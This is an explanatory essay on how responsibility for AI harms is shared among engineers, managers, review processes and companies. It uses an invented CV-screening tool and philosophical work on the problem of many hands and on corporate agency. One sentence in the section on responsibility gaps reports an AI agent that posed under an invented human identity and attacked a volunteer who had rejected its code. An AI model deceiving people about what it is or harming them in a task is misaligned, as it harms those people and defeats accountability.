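# Who is accountable for AI ethics inside a company: individual responsibility and standardised process

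## Two answers to the question of who is accountable, and the terms needed to compare them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide who inside the firm is accountable for the harm their products may do. One answer is individual responsibility, which means that engineers and managers must think about the effects of what they make and take the blame if they do not. Companies also use standardised processes, which are fixed procedures that apply to every project, whoever runs it, and leave a record. Examples are codes of conduct, checklists, review boards and release thresholds. The two approaches can support each other, but they can also fail together when an engineer assumes that the review will catch a fault and the reviewer assumes that the engineers have already looked for it.

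IBM's *Accountability*, a page of guidance for designers and developers, takes the personal approach. IBM holds "every person involved in the creation of AI" accountable for thinking about how the system will affect the world, and holds the companies invested in the system accountable too. The page also includes a journalist's comment on a 2018 survey in which nearly half of the programmers thought the people creating AI should be responsible for considering its ramifications: "Not the bosses. Not the middle managers. The coders."

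Other companies point to a procedure that a project must go through. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) told product teams to complete a written assessment of each AI system and get all required approvals before development starts. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves the release of new models.

In practice, firms mix the two. IBM itself has run an AI ethics board since 2019. In a review of the board's first five years, IBM (2024) explained that employees in each business unit, called "focal points", assess proposed uses of AI and forward cases to the board where necessary. SAP (2022), a German maker of business software, has a *Global AI Ethics Policy* whose current version took effect in June 2026. It requires every employee who plays an active part in an AI system's life to ensure, within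 the scope of their role, that the system follows the company's principles. An AI Ethics Office supports these employees, and SAP puts every use case through an impact assessment and may stop the high-risk ones.

### One product, from data to use

Suppose a software company decides to sell a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants for employers. The company and its staff are invented, but the rules they follow are mostly Microsoft's from 2022, used here because Microsoft published them requirement by requirement. Microsoft has since rewritten them, so they illustrate how such a procedure works but may differ from the current wording.

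| Step | Who acts | Who approves | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | The product manager describes the intended use and its likely effects | Reviewers whom the company's compliance rules identify | The reviewers, by withholding approval |
| Data | Data engineers collect old applications and hiring results | The product manager | The product manager, or an engineer who objects and gets a hearing |
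| Training and testing | Engineers train the model, and a tester compares results across groups | The product manager, after consulting reviewers and a lawyer | The product manager or the reviewers |
| Release | The product manager applies for release | A release review, then the vice president in charge of the product | The vice president, and the review if its approval is binding |
| Use | An employer's recruiter reads the ranking and invites applicants | The recruiter's manager | The recruiter, by overriding the ranking, or the software company, by withdrawing the tool |

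The procedure starts before anyone writes code, when the product manager fills in an impact assessment, a document that sets out what a system is for, whom it may affect and how. A CV-screening tool would probably get a second, stricter review. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the company's Sensitive Uses programme covers systems that could have "a consequential impact on an individual's legal status or life opportunities". The programme handled more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026.

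Microsoft's teams must write down what data the system needs, given the people and places it will serve, and evaluate every data set against that description. They must also identify demographic groups at risk of worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors, and collect data to close gaps. If the old applications come from employers who seldom hired women over fifty, the data engineers are best placed to see this. Microsoft's data requirements call for evaluation and documentation but no separate approval, so if the engineers decide that the data are good enough, the next scheduled review by someone outside the team may come only when the tool moves to a new release stage.

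For fairness tests, the team sets a minimum that every group should reach on each measure and a maximum difference between groups. For example, the team might require a hiring tool to shortlist at least 80% of qualified applicants in every group, with a gap of no more than 5 percentage points between groups. If the tester finds 88% for men under fifty and 79% for women over fifty, the tool misses both targets. Microsoft's 2022 fairness requirements then oblige the team to reassess the design and the training data, consult a lawyer about trade-offs, document any justifiable reasons for the gap and tell customers about disparities that remain, but they do not ban release. Similarly, under Microsoft's rules on human oversight, if a system misses its criteria, the team and the reviewers agree on a plan for managing the gap until they can close it. When a system misses a threshold of this kind,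 people must do more work and disclose the result, but somebody still has to judge whether to release it.

A decision right is the recognised authority to settle a question, such as whether to release a model. In the invented company, the vice president holds this right, reads a summary and signs.

After the sale, much of the control passes to the employer. SAP holds its customers "solely responsible" for using AI systems within their intended purpose and within the law. Microsoft's teams must identify the people who will oversee a system after deployment, and design it so that those people know when to override it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The developer also keeps some duties. If evidence shows that a system does not do its job, Microsoft's teams must either stop advertising that use and warn current customers, fix the gap,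 or discontinue the system.

### Moral responsibility, role responsibility, accountability and liability

A year after the release of an AI hiring tool, an employer using it notices that hardly any women over fifty reach the interview stage, and a journalist asks who is responsible. "Responsibility" can mean four things, and a person can have any one without the others.

Moral responsibility means being open to justified praise or blame for an act or its results, whatever the law or the job description says. One of the data engineers looked after storage and had no duty to check the data for fairness, but noticed how few older women appeared among the past hires. The engineer kept quiet because the deadline was close, and deserves some blame for that even though no manager will ask about it and no court will punish it.

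Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a post, such as testing a model or approving a release. The company told an analyst to compile monthly figures on the rankings. The analyst did so carefully and sent them to a mailbox that nobody opened. The analyst met this duty and so did nothing to deserve blame or punishment, but it was nobody's job to ask what the figures showed.

A person is accountable for a decision if they must explain and justify it to someone entitled to ask, and face consequences if the justification is inadequate. For example, if a vice president signs off on a release and then leaves, the successor has to defend the decision to the company's directors and may lose a bonus or the job, even though someone else held the post and its duties at the time.

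Liability is exposure to legal penalties or damages, which can fall on a company, a person or both. With a product like this it would usually fall on a company. But the owner of a small recruitment agency might trade without forming a company and leave the daily work to a manager. If a recruiter there uses the tool in a way that breaks discrimination law, the owner may owe damages without having done anything blameworthy, because many legal systems make employers pay for wrongs that their staff commit at work. Under the strictest form of that rule, no explanation from the owner removes the liability. Accountability is different because a good enough explanation can end the matter.

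One person can have all four. If the vice president had read the tester's figures and signed anyway to meet a sales target, accountability would be easy to assign, at least where the law applies to individual managers. The CV tool case is harder because several people each contributed a small part to the harm, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

By these definitions, IBM's sentence describes less than the word "accountable" suggests. IBM asks everyone to consider the system's impact, which is a duty, but does not say on its page who can ask whether they did so or what happens if they did not. Approval procedures can have the same gap. A signature on an impact assessment is useful because it shows who approved the tool, but the reviewer becomes accountable only if somebody can later demand the reasons and act on a poor answer.

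One way to make clear who is accountable is a written agreement. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe a "role-level accountability contract", which sets the limits of each role's responsibility and identifies who is accountable when a system goes wrong. They expect it to keep developers thinking about ethics at every step, but warn that it may stress employees at all levels.

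### The parts of a standardised process

A code of conduct is a written statement of what employees must and must not do. A checklist is a list of questions or steps that a team must complete before its work may proceed. The main difference between a checklist and an impact assessment is that an impact assessment requires written reasoning about one particular system, while ticks may be enough to complete a checklist.

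A review board examines projects against ethical or safety criteria and advises on, approves or refuses them. An ethics office is a unit whose job is to bring the company's work into line with stated values, and its staff often run the reviews. At Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, product managers in the Office of Ethical and Humane Use work through a product's likely risks with the team building it. Microsoft's equivalent, the Office of Responsible AI, reports into the company's board of directors, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*.

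In an internal audit, employees independent of the product team check whether people followed the company's rules. An auditor of the CV tool would ask to see the fairness results and the approval, and find out whether anybody read the monthly figures. Auditors hope to catch decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice, or between its practice and the results the policy was meant to bring. The analyst's unopened mailbox is a small example of decoupling.

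A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google's framework is built around "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company mitigates them. Microsoft has committed to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. It made this commitment in its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme through which AI developers publicly describe their risk practices.

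Lu and colleagues drew their catalogue from 205 academic works and 69 other items, such as company publications, and they list drawbacks as well as benefits. A code of ethics relies on individuals to do the right thing with little monitoring, a committee may lack the expertise for a particular case, and risk assessment often happens only once.

### From principles to procedures

Companies built these arrangements in stages. IBM appointed an AI ethics leader in 2015, and in 2018 both IBM and SAP published statements of principles. In 2019 IBM formed an ethics board to apply its principles, and Microsoft wrote the first version of its Standard. By 2022 firms were turning principles into binding rules. SAP adopted a policy that binds all its employees, and Microsoft (2022) presented its second Standard as a step beyond "the high-level principles that have dominated the AI landscape to date".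 Safety frameworks came next. Microsoft published its first in February 2025 and updated it in early 2026, partly to cover the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Older bodies have also changed their remit, and IBM now has a Responsible Technology Board, which also covers quantum computing.

The early statements drew doubts almost immediately. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) noted that at least 84 initiatives had published principles or similar commitments, and that many had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. He argued that this resemblance was falsely reassuring, because principles work in medicine thanks to institutions that AI development lacks.

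Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe patients a legal duty to act in their interests. The maker of a CV-screening tool has a paying customer, shareholders and applicants who never chose the product, and these people want different things. Medicine has also long been deciding what a good doctor does, with much of that work done in response to disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Hospitals have ethics committees and precedents to help them apply a principle to a case, whereas a developer who reads that AI must be "fair" has to decide alone what that means. A doctor who behaves badly can lose the licence to practise, but a software engineer expelled from a professional association may carry on working.

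Mittelstadt considered the objection that hospitals also worry about money and that private companies develop many therapies. Mittelstadt answered that strict regulation stops medical institutions from sacrificing patients to those pressures, and that AI had no comparable unified framework. This part of the argument is now dated, because the European Union's AI Act, which Microsoft's 2026 report describes as moving into enforcement, places legal duties on the companies that provide and deploy AI systems. The Act does not make AI development a licensed profession, so the comparison with the doctor's licence still holds.

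The paper is also an early statement of the worry that companies publish principles to improve their reputations and delay regulation. This is often called ethics washing, which means signalling a commitment to ethics without acting on it. Mittelstadt thought the charge was hard to dismiss, because a developer can sign a vague code without giving anything up and gain trust at once.

Mittelstadt's remedies would make both individuals and organisations accountable. One is to license the developers of high-risk systems, so that individual engineers would have a licence to lose. Another is to apply AI ethics to businesses as well as professionals, on the ground that talk of unethical individuals distracts from unethical organisations and business models. The data engineers behind the CV tool could have found more applications from women over fifty, but whoever decided to sell the product was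 responsible for deciding whether employers should rank people by machine at all.

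## When an engineer or manager is personally responsible

Working on a harmful product is not enough to make someone deserve blame for it. Philosophers usually ask whether the person contributed to the harm, whether they knew or should have known it might happen, and whether they could have acted otherwise. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) applies these conditions to officials and executives after disasters such as the Gulf oil spill. They apply equally well to the staff behind the CV-screening tool.

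### Three people behind one product

Suppose an engineer put together the tool's training data from old applications and never checked whom the employers had hired. The product manager saw the tester's results, including the nine-point gap between men under fifty and women over fifty, but told the vice president in a one-page summary that testing was complete. The vice president had promised the sales team a launch that quarter and signed without asking for the figures.

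All three contributed to the harm. The standard test of contribution is whether the outcome would have happened without the person's act. Better data would have produced a fairer ranking, and the company could not have sold the tool without the product manager's application or the vice president's signature. But the employers who supplied the old applications also pass this test, so it cannot be used to decide who is to blame. Thompson adds that whether a person is a main cause or just one of many depends partly on what we expect of someone in their post. An oil executive who neglected a duty may be one of the most important causes of a spill, even if the workers on the rig did more to bring it about.

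The three differ more clearly in what they knew. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. The product manager knew about the gap, so has no such excuse. The engineer did not know but could have found out by counting, and checking the data was part of the job. The vice president did not know either, and might say that nobody can read every test result. Thompson argues that executives are responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly, even if they could not have foreseen the specific mistake or who would make it. Here the vice president created the incentive by promising a launch date. If the vice president had asked for the figures and the product manager had falsified them, the vice president's ignorance would be a good excuse.

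Some people have more freedom to act otherwise than others. The engineer could not have stopped the release but could have raised a concern. The product manager could have delayed the application, though this would have meant an awkward meeting. The vice president could have refused. When officials say "I had no choice", Thompson takes them to mean that they did not choose their options. He borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must either throw the cargo overboard or let the ship sink. The captain still chooses, and we judge the choice by the alternatives that were available.

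On these facts, the product manager deserves the most blame, for hiding a known problem. The vice president deserves nearly as much, for having the most power in the company and using it with very little care. The engineer is to blame for the unchecked data but not for the decision to sell. Thompson recommends being this precise about what each person is to blame for. It may be easy to name the person who should have checked the training data even when it is hard to name anyone who made the tool discriminate.

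### The problem of many hands

That case is fairly easy because the product manager kept silent. In a harder version, nobody hides anything. The testers compare men with women, and older applicants with younger ones, as their instructions require, and find only small gaps. Nobody tests women over fifty as a group, because the data team assumes that the testers will, and the testers assume that the reviewers would have asked for the check if it were needed. Each of the sixty people working on the tool does a reasonable job, but it still turns older women away.

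Thompson (1980) gave the problem of many hands its classic statement, in an article about public officials. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only so far as they contributed to it, knew or should have known about it, and could have acted otherwise.
2. In a large organisation many people contribute to each outcome, and most of the contributions are small or easy to replace.
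3. Most contributors know only their own part of the work.
4. Most of them choose between options that somebody else has set.
5. So there may be nobody who meets the conditions in step 1 for the outcome as a whole, however bad it is.

People usually blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. Blaming leaders for something they could not have prevented treats them unfairly, or lets them "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. If we blame only the organisation (whether a company can deserve blame at all is disputed), everyone inside it is equally guilty or equally innocent, including the tester who objected and the manager who ignored the objection. Thompson instead kept personal responsibility and examined people's excuses one at a time.

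In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making the problem of many hands worse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the warning and extends it to machine learning. Responsibility is spread across four levels. A software company often has no single person who makes all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, and some modules come from outside the firm. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Hardware, or its connection with the code, can also cause the fault. Machine learning adds to the problem because developers build on pre-trained models that are also the work of many people.

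Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability. First, developers call an error a "bug", as if it were nobody's fault. This is even easier with machine learning, where everyone expects some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is right 94% of the time in tests. If it does worse in use, the developers can blame a bug when the real cause was their own negligence. Second, people blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Third, companies own software and profit from it while disclaiming liability in their terms of service.

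Some of these barriers can be overcome. Cooper and colleagues think that tracing harm through a chain of components is a solvable technical challenge, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) links the "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains partly to poor record-keeping. If the company had recorded who was to test which groups, someone could have seen the gap in the plan before release.

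### A share of the blame, or all of it

When nobody caused a harm alone, each person who contributed can still bear some of the blame. Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that each person's blame does not always shrink as more people join in. He relies on the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that "responsibility is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed, each is fully responsible for the death, although neither is solely responsible.

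More often, AI causes harm only when several contributions combine. Kiener describes a self-driving car whose software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. The owner has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet surfaces, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener thinks the engineer and the owner each partly caused the whole crash, so it is a mistake to hold each responsible for only a part of it. A death or the rejection of a job applicant cannot be divided into parts.

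How much responsibility each contributor has depends on whether causing a result means supplying the force that produces it or making a difference to whether it happens. An assassin whose bullet would have killed on its own supplied more of the force than one whose bullet killed only in combination with another's. But the assassin whose bullet needed help made more of a difference, because without that bullet the victim would have lived.

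None of this solves the harder version of the CV case. Several people can each be fully to blame only if each did something blameworthy, and the sixty employees may not have. Thompson similarly admits that the damage done by a large organisation is often greater than all the individual faults together. He proposes putting named people in charge of monitoring how the organisation works and changing it where necessary, so that next time somebody can be blamed for a bad structure.

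Thompson still wants investigators to look for individual faults first, and he criticises the 9/11 Commission for deliberately blaming no one. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thinks a report that ignores individual responsibility is a poor guide for future decision-makers.

### A responsibility gap or an abundance

Machine learning may also make it hard to blame anyone for harm, even when only one person built the system. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict or control what it will do, so they don't meet the usual conditions for blame. The machine cannot deserve blame either, so if it harms someone, there is a "responsibility gap" in which no one can be blamed.

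Kiener argues that the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own. We would be appalled if the driver shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with them. The driver owes the parents an answer, even if it is only "I did my best". Kiener draws from this a general principle he calls strict moral answerability, which holds that anyone who causes, or helps to cause, a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. Everyone who develops or uses a hiring tool has a duty to guard against discrimination. If the tool discriminates, the engineers, testers, compliance officers, designers, executives and users may all owe the applicants an answer.

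The applicants cannot question everyone, and picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position can volunteer to take responsibility, and others can then demand answers from that person without injustice.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Matthias was worried about control, and so about blame, while strict moral answerability is about explanations. Someone who believes in a responsibility gap can agree that forty people owe the applicants an explanation and still think none of them deserves blame. Kiener accepts blame where the answers reveal a fault, but he replies that once there is a fair system for demanding answers, his critics must show why we also need blame. That may not satisfy an applicant who missed out on a job. Accountability, in the sense used for company decisions, includes facing consequences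 when the answer is inadequate.

A simpler reply to Matthias applies to most hiring tools. If executives can be responsible for a mistake because they knew that kind of mistake was likely, the same standard should apply to engineers. Anyone who trains a tool on past hiring decisions should know that it may repeat past discrimination. They cannot predict which applicants the tool will wrongly reject, but that does not excuse them for failing to check for discrimination.

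The worry about a gap is stronger for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible unless the arrangement changes. They drew up 20 such conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent with an invented human identity attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code, and nobody could identify its operator. Somebody presumably set the agent running, so there may well be a person to blame who can't be found. If operators had to register their agents, they would be much easier to identify.

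### Four common excuses

Some of the developers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022) argued, in effect, that they had only built a component. One compared this to selling pipe-making equipment to a customer who then makes gun barrels, and saw no way to stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun". The excuse is fair if the component has countless uses and its maker could neither foresee nor control the harmful one. The engineer who prepared data for the CV tool cannot use this excuse, because the data had only one use. Makers of general-purpose components still have some duties, such as explaining what the components are unsuitable for. Cooper and colleagues note that the creator of a pre-trained model may be partly to blame if they leave its intended use vague. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly proposes that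 regulators divide responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

Employees can often truthfully say "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because most of them are replaceable. Thompson points out that if this excused one person, it would also excuse each replacement, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore asks whether the act would have been necessary to the outcome if nobody else had been ready to do the same. An engineer who knowingly writes a discriminatory filter meets this test even if five colleagues would have written it instead, and the colleagues are not responsible because they did not write it. The availability of a replacement may matter when the engineer is considering whether resigning would prevent the harm, but it does not reduce the blame for having written the filter.

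A product manager who gives the company's lawyer all the facts and reasonably relies on the answer is not to blame if the lawyer gets the law wrong. But a lawful product can still be unfair, so the lawyer's approval gives a manager who already knows about a nine-point gap between older women and younger men no reason to think the product is fair. Legal approval is no excuse at all if the manager left the figures out of the file. If the lawyer saw the gap and said nothing, the lawyer is also to blame, but this does not reduce the manager's blame.

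"My manager told me to" reduces blame more than the other excuses do, but how much depends on how serious the harm is and what the engineer would lose by refusing. A junior engineer who would lose a work visa deserves less blame than a senior one with three job offers. The manager is to blame for giving the order, but an order to meet a deadline does not excuse an engineer for keeping quiet about biased data. Engineers also have options between obeying and resigning. One engineer told Widder and Nafus about a client who wanted to use computer vision to track garment workers. The training videos showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and the system would have counted their breaks as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. She avoided doing the harm, but a more patient client might have got the system anyway.

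### How developers see their own responsibility

Widder and Nafus wanted to know why the questions in ethics guidelines often seemed irrelevant to the engineers answering them. They interviewed 27 people who work on AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, including employees of eight companies, university researchers and open-source contributors. All but one were men. The participants readily agreed that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that harm was "another person's job to address".

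The reason they gave depended on where they worked between research and the final user. A researcher who had found a better way to optimise models saw no special danger in it because its uses were endless. An engineer who built machine-translation demonstrations did not check them for bias because he expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought the client was ultimately responsible. The technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients was much closer to the users and could see how someone might misuse the product, but was glad that program managers dealt with the customers. Being closer to the users made harm easier to see but did not stop people from passing on the responsibility.

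Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing about the rest. Modularity is meant to speed up development, though studies disagree about how well it works. It also gives engineers a respectable reason to ignore what happens beyond their own part. The same people reasoned differently outside work. One found it hard to tell friends and family that work on a general-purpose framework had nothing to do with drone strikes, and another wanted the employer to say where the software was used.

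The sample is small and came partly through the researchers' own contacts, so it cannot show how common these attitudes are. The interviews are also at least four years old, and many engineers now review AI-written code instead of writing their own. Newer evidence is scarce. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of studies, found relatively little about supply chains, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still cites Widder and Nafus on developers who accept responsibility only for the components they control.

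*The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) reports interviews with 40 developers around the world, held between February and October 2022. Of the 37 who answered a question about moral uncertainty, 27 had been unsure of the right thing to do with a data set or model in the previous five years. The researchers also asked where developers had gone or would go for help. Fifteen named colleagues, 11 named managers and nine said there was nowhere to go. Only one would have asked the people affected by the system, and none mentioned a code of ethics. A robotics developer explained that during development "nobody is going to ask you how ethical issues were considered", but that people who complain later will want to know why you did it. Developers who volunteer to talk about ethics for 45 minutes probably notice dilemmas more than most, so the interviews may overstate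 how often developers recognise one. If some of these volunteers had nowhere to go, less interested developers are unlikely to be better off.

*Excuses, excuses* (2025), a later paper by the same authors, uses existing studies to test the excuses that go with the problem of many hands. It concludes that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their job description covers, but have no strong community of peers who could examine their choices. This is more hopeful than Widder and Nafus's account, but the two are compatible, because someone can feel responsible for AI in general and still think that checking a particular data set for bias is somebody else's job.

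Researchers may know that their work could be misused and still be unable to prevent it. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, examines civilian research that ends up in military and surveillance systems. It describes a "dual-use agency gap" between the ethical responsibility that people place on researchers and the researchers' power over how others use their work. It argues that this gap grows as research moves further from the places where the systems operate. The argument draws on existing scholarship, not new interviews. If the argument is right, many researchers have a partial excuse, because they could not have stopped the military use. They still choose their projects and employers, and usually have some say over what they publish. Whoever signed the contract with the military customer had much more control, and so has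 much less of an excuse.

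## Whether a company can itself be responsible

If sixty people each do a reasonable job and their product still discriminates, there may be nobody whose fault is proportionate to the harm. Some philosophers think the company itself can deserve the blame in such a case. They mean literally that the company made a wrong decision, and that its responsibility is more than the sum of its employees' responsibility. Others think that only human beings can deserve blame, and that "the company did it" is shorthand for something people did.

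The philosopher Philip Pettit illustrates the problem with the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy about safety from top to bottom. But the law looked for a liable individual and held nobody responsible to a degree that fitted the deaths (List, 2019, *Group Responsibility*).

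List, who worked out much of the theory of group responsibility with Pettit, warns that we cannot conclude a company was responsible just because no individual was. If an unforeseeable stampede injures people in a town centre and the pedestrians, the police and the council did nothing wrong, then nobody is to blame, however much we might want somebody to be. Anyone who wants to blame the ferry company has to show that a company can deserve blame.

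### The company as an agent

Peter French made the best-known early attempt to show that a company can itself be responsible in 1979. He pointed out that every company has what he called an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. When employees follow the structure, their separate acts become an act of the company, done for the company's reasons. For example, a vice president might approve a hiring tool to earn a bonus, while the company releases it because its policy is to expand into recruitment software. French inferred that companies have intentions, and in *Corporate Moral Agency* he called them "full-fledged moral persons".

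French also distinguished between finding out who did something and holding someone to account for it. Holding someone to account requires an existing relationship, such as a contract, a promise or an appointment. Companies often enter such relationships, so it is easy to see how a software company could owe its customers an answer, but harder to see how it could deserve blame.

Pettit took up that question in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), and he and List developed the answer in *Group Agency* (2011). As List restates it, the argument runs roughly like this:

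1. An agent can be held responsible if it can judge its choices morally and act on those judgements, has access to the information it needs, and controls what it does.
2. Some organised groups, including companies, are agents. They have beliefs and goals, and they act on them.
3. A company can have procedures for making moral judgements and acting on them. It can also gather information and choose between alternatives.
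4. So some companies can be held responsible for what they do.

List supports the second step by looking at how social scientists explain behaviour. Economists describe a firm as pursuing profit based on its beliefs about the market, and some theorists of international relations describe states in similar terms. List says that if scientists cannot explain what something does without treating it as an agent, we have a reason to think it is one, though other considerations could outweigh that reason.

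The third step is true of only some companies. A firm does not meet the conditions if nobody in it can raise a moral objection that might change a decision. Pettit also gives a simpler version of the argument in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*. He argues that companies are "conversable" agents, meaning roughly that others can reason with them and hold them to what they say, and that any conversable agent is fit to be held responsible.

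### A release that no reviewer wanted

The voting paradox is the standard answer to the objection that a company's decisions are just its members' decisions added together. Suppose three reviewers, A, B and C, decide whether a company releases an AI model. They vote separately on whether the tests are valid, whether the safeguards are adequate and whether misuse is unlikely, and the company releases the model only if all three findings pass.

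| | Tests valid? | Safeguards adequate? | Misuse unlikely? | Would this reviewer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each finding passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the model. But each reviewer thinks a different condition has not been met, and would refuse to release the model when judging it as a whole.

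List illustrates the same pattern with three judges deciding a contract case, an example that goes back to a 1986 article by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. If the reviewers also took a majority vote on the release, the company's official position would be that the model met every condition for release but should not be released. List and Pettit showed that any democratic group that wants consistent views on connected questions must sometimes depart from what most of its members think about one of them. They see this as a reason to treat the group's view as belonging to the group itself.

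If each reviewer independently has a 90% chance of saying yes to each finding, the exact pattern in the table occurs in only about 0.3% of reviews (six possible arrangements, each with a probability of 0.9⁶ × 0.1³). But on the same assumption, all three findings pass by majority vote in 92% of reviews, while a majority of reviewers would approve the model as a whole in only 82%. So in about one review in ten, the company would release a model that at least two of its three reviewers would have refused. Real reviewers would probably disagree in this way less often, because they read the same documents and talk to each other.

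None of the three reviewers supported the release, so none is responsible for it if reviewers are responsible only for outcomes they supported. But each finding passed by a single vote, so any of the three could have stopped the release by changing one yes to a no. Moen (2023) bases an objection on this kind of control in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, arguing that members of a group can vote strategically to get the result they want, so they control the group's view and are responsible for what it does.

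Moen is right that the reviewers had power, but strategic voting would be a bad way to use it in a safety review. Reviewer A believes the tests are valid, so marking them invalid to block the release would put a false finding on file, send engineers to repair a sound test, and hide A's real worry, which is misuse. It is fairer to judge A by what A did after the count. A deserves some blame if A saw that the model was going out and did not object, but may deserve none if the reviewers voted separately and never saw the totals.

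The case for blaming the company is stronger here than in the stampede. The company's own rule led to the release, and the company had all the information it needed, because the three objections were in its files. A manager who read the votes row by row could have seen that nobody wanted to release the model.

### Whether the company is anything more than its people

Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, argues that the case for a separate corporate agent rests on an elementary mistake connected with the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A heap of stones can weigh a tonne although no stone in it does, but this doesn't make the heap something separate from the stones. Likewise, a company can release a model that no one person released, because several people released it together.

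This weakens any argument that moves directly from "no single employee did it" to "so the company did". It weakens the voting paradox less, because there the reviewers together reached a result that all of them rejected. But Velasquez could reply that the reviewers were following a rule other people wrote, and that those people and the reviewers are the only agents involved.

Velasquez also thinks that companies only behave as if they had intentions. We say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warm, but we don't blame it for what it does. List accepts that a thermostat counts as a very simple agent by his definition, but says that responsibility requires much more, above all the ability to make moral judgements. He also accepts that companies are almost certainly not conscious. The disagreement is therefore about whether something that has no feelings, including guilt, can really make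 a moral judgement. List's conditions don't mention feelings, so they will seem incomplete to anyone who thinks that blame is partly an attempt to make wrongdoers feel the wrong they have done.

David Rönnegard, another critic, argues that companies lack autonomy because a company can choose only through people who choose. List replies that a person acts only through muscles and a brain, yet we hold the person responsible and not the cerebellum. The analogy is weak where it matters most here, because an engineer, unlike a muscle, can refuse. List answers that even if a body part were an agent, the person's actions would still be the person's own. That may be so, but the body part would then bear some responsibility too.

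Rönnegard (2024) wants companies to remain under control, and proposes in *Corporate Accountability. Not Moral Responsibility* that business ethics should rely less on moral demands addressed to companies and more on political philosophy and the rule of law. A regulator could still demand an explanation from a company that made a discriminatory hiring tool, and a court could still fine the company. The company would be accountable and liable without being morally responsible, which would be enough for many practical purposes.

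Danley pointed out a problem specific to French's version of the theory in a reply that is also called *Corporate Moral Agency*. If an act belongs to the company only when it follows the company's decision structure, and the company's rules forbid illegal acts, then the company can never break the law, though its employees can. An AI developer could publish a policy against releasing untested models, reward managers who ignored it, and then disown every untested release. French's defenders can avoid this by counting the rules a company actually follows, including unwritten ones. That is the better reading anyway, since otherwise the firms with the widest gap between policy and practice would be the hardest to blame.

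### Punishment, and the worry about a screen

Critics also say that nobody can punish a company except through its people. It cannot go to prison, and any fine is ultimately paid by shareholders, who may have known nothing, or by employees and customers. List suggests fines on the company's assets and limits on its permission to operate, such as a temporary ban. These hurt people too, but so does sending a parent to prison, and we do not conclude that the parent should not be punished. A ban can also stop a badly run company from doing the same thing again, a purpose that does not depend on making anyone suffer.

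The more practical worry is that blaming the company could shield the people who run it. Executives may prefer to say that "the organisation" failed, especially if it pays the fine and they keep their bonuses. The philosophical reply is that blaming the company need not excuse anyone, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between it and its executives. List thinks individuals can be responsible for a group's conduct if they knowingly and voluntarily carried out its decisions, authorised them, or designed the organisation that made them. A product manager who hides a nine-point gap in a fairness test is to blame for that whether or not the company is also to blame.

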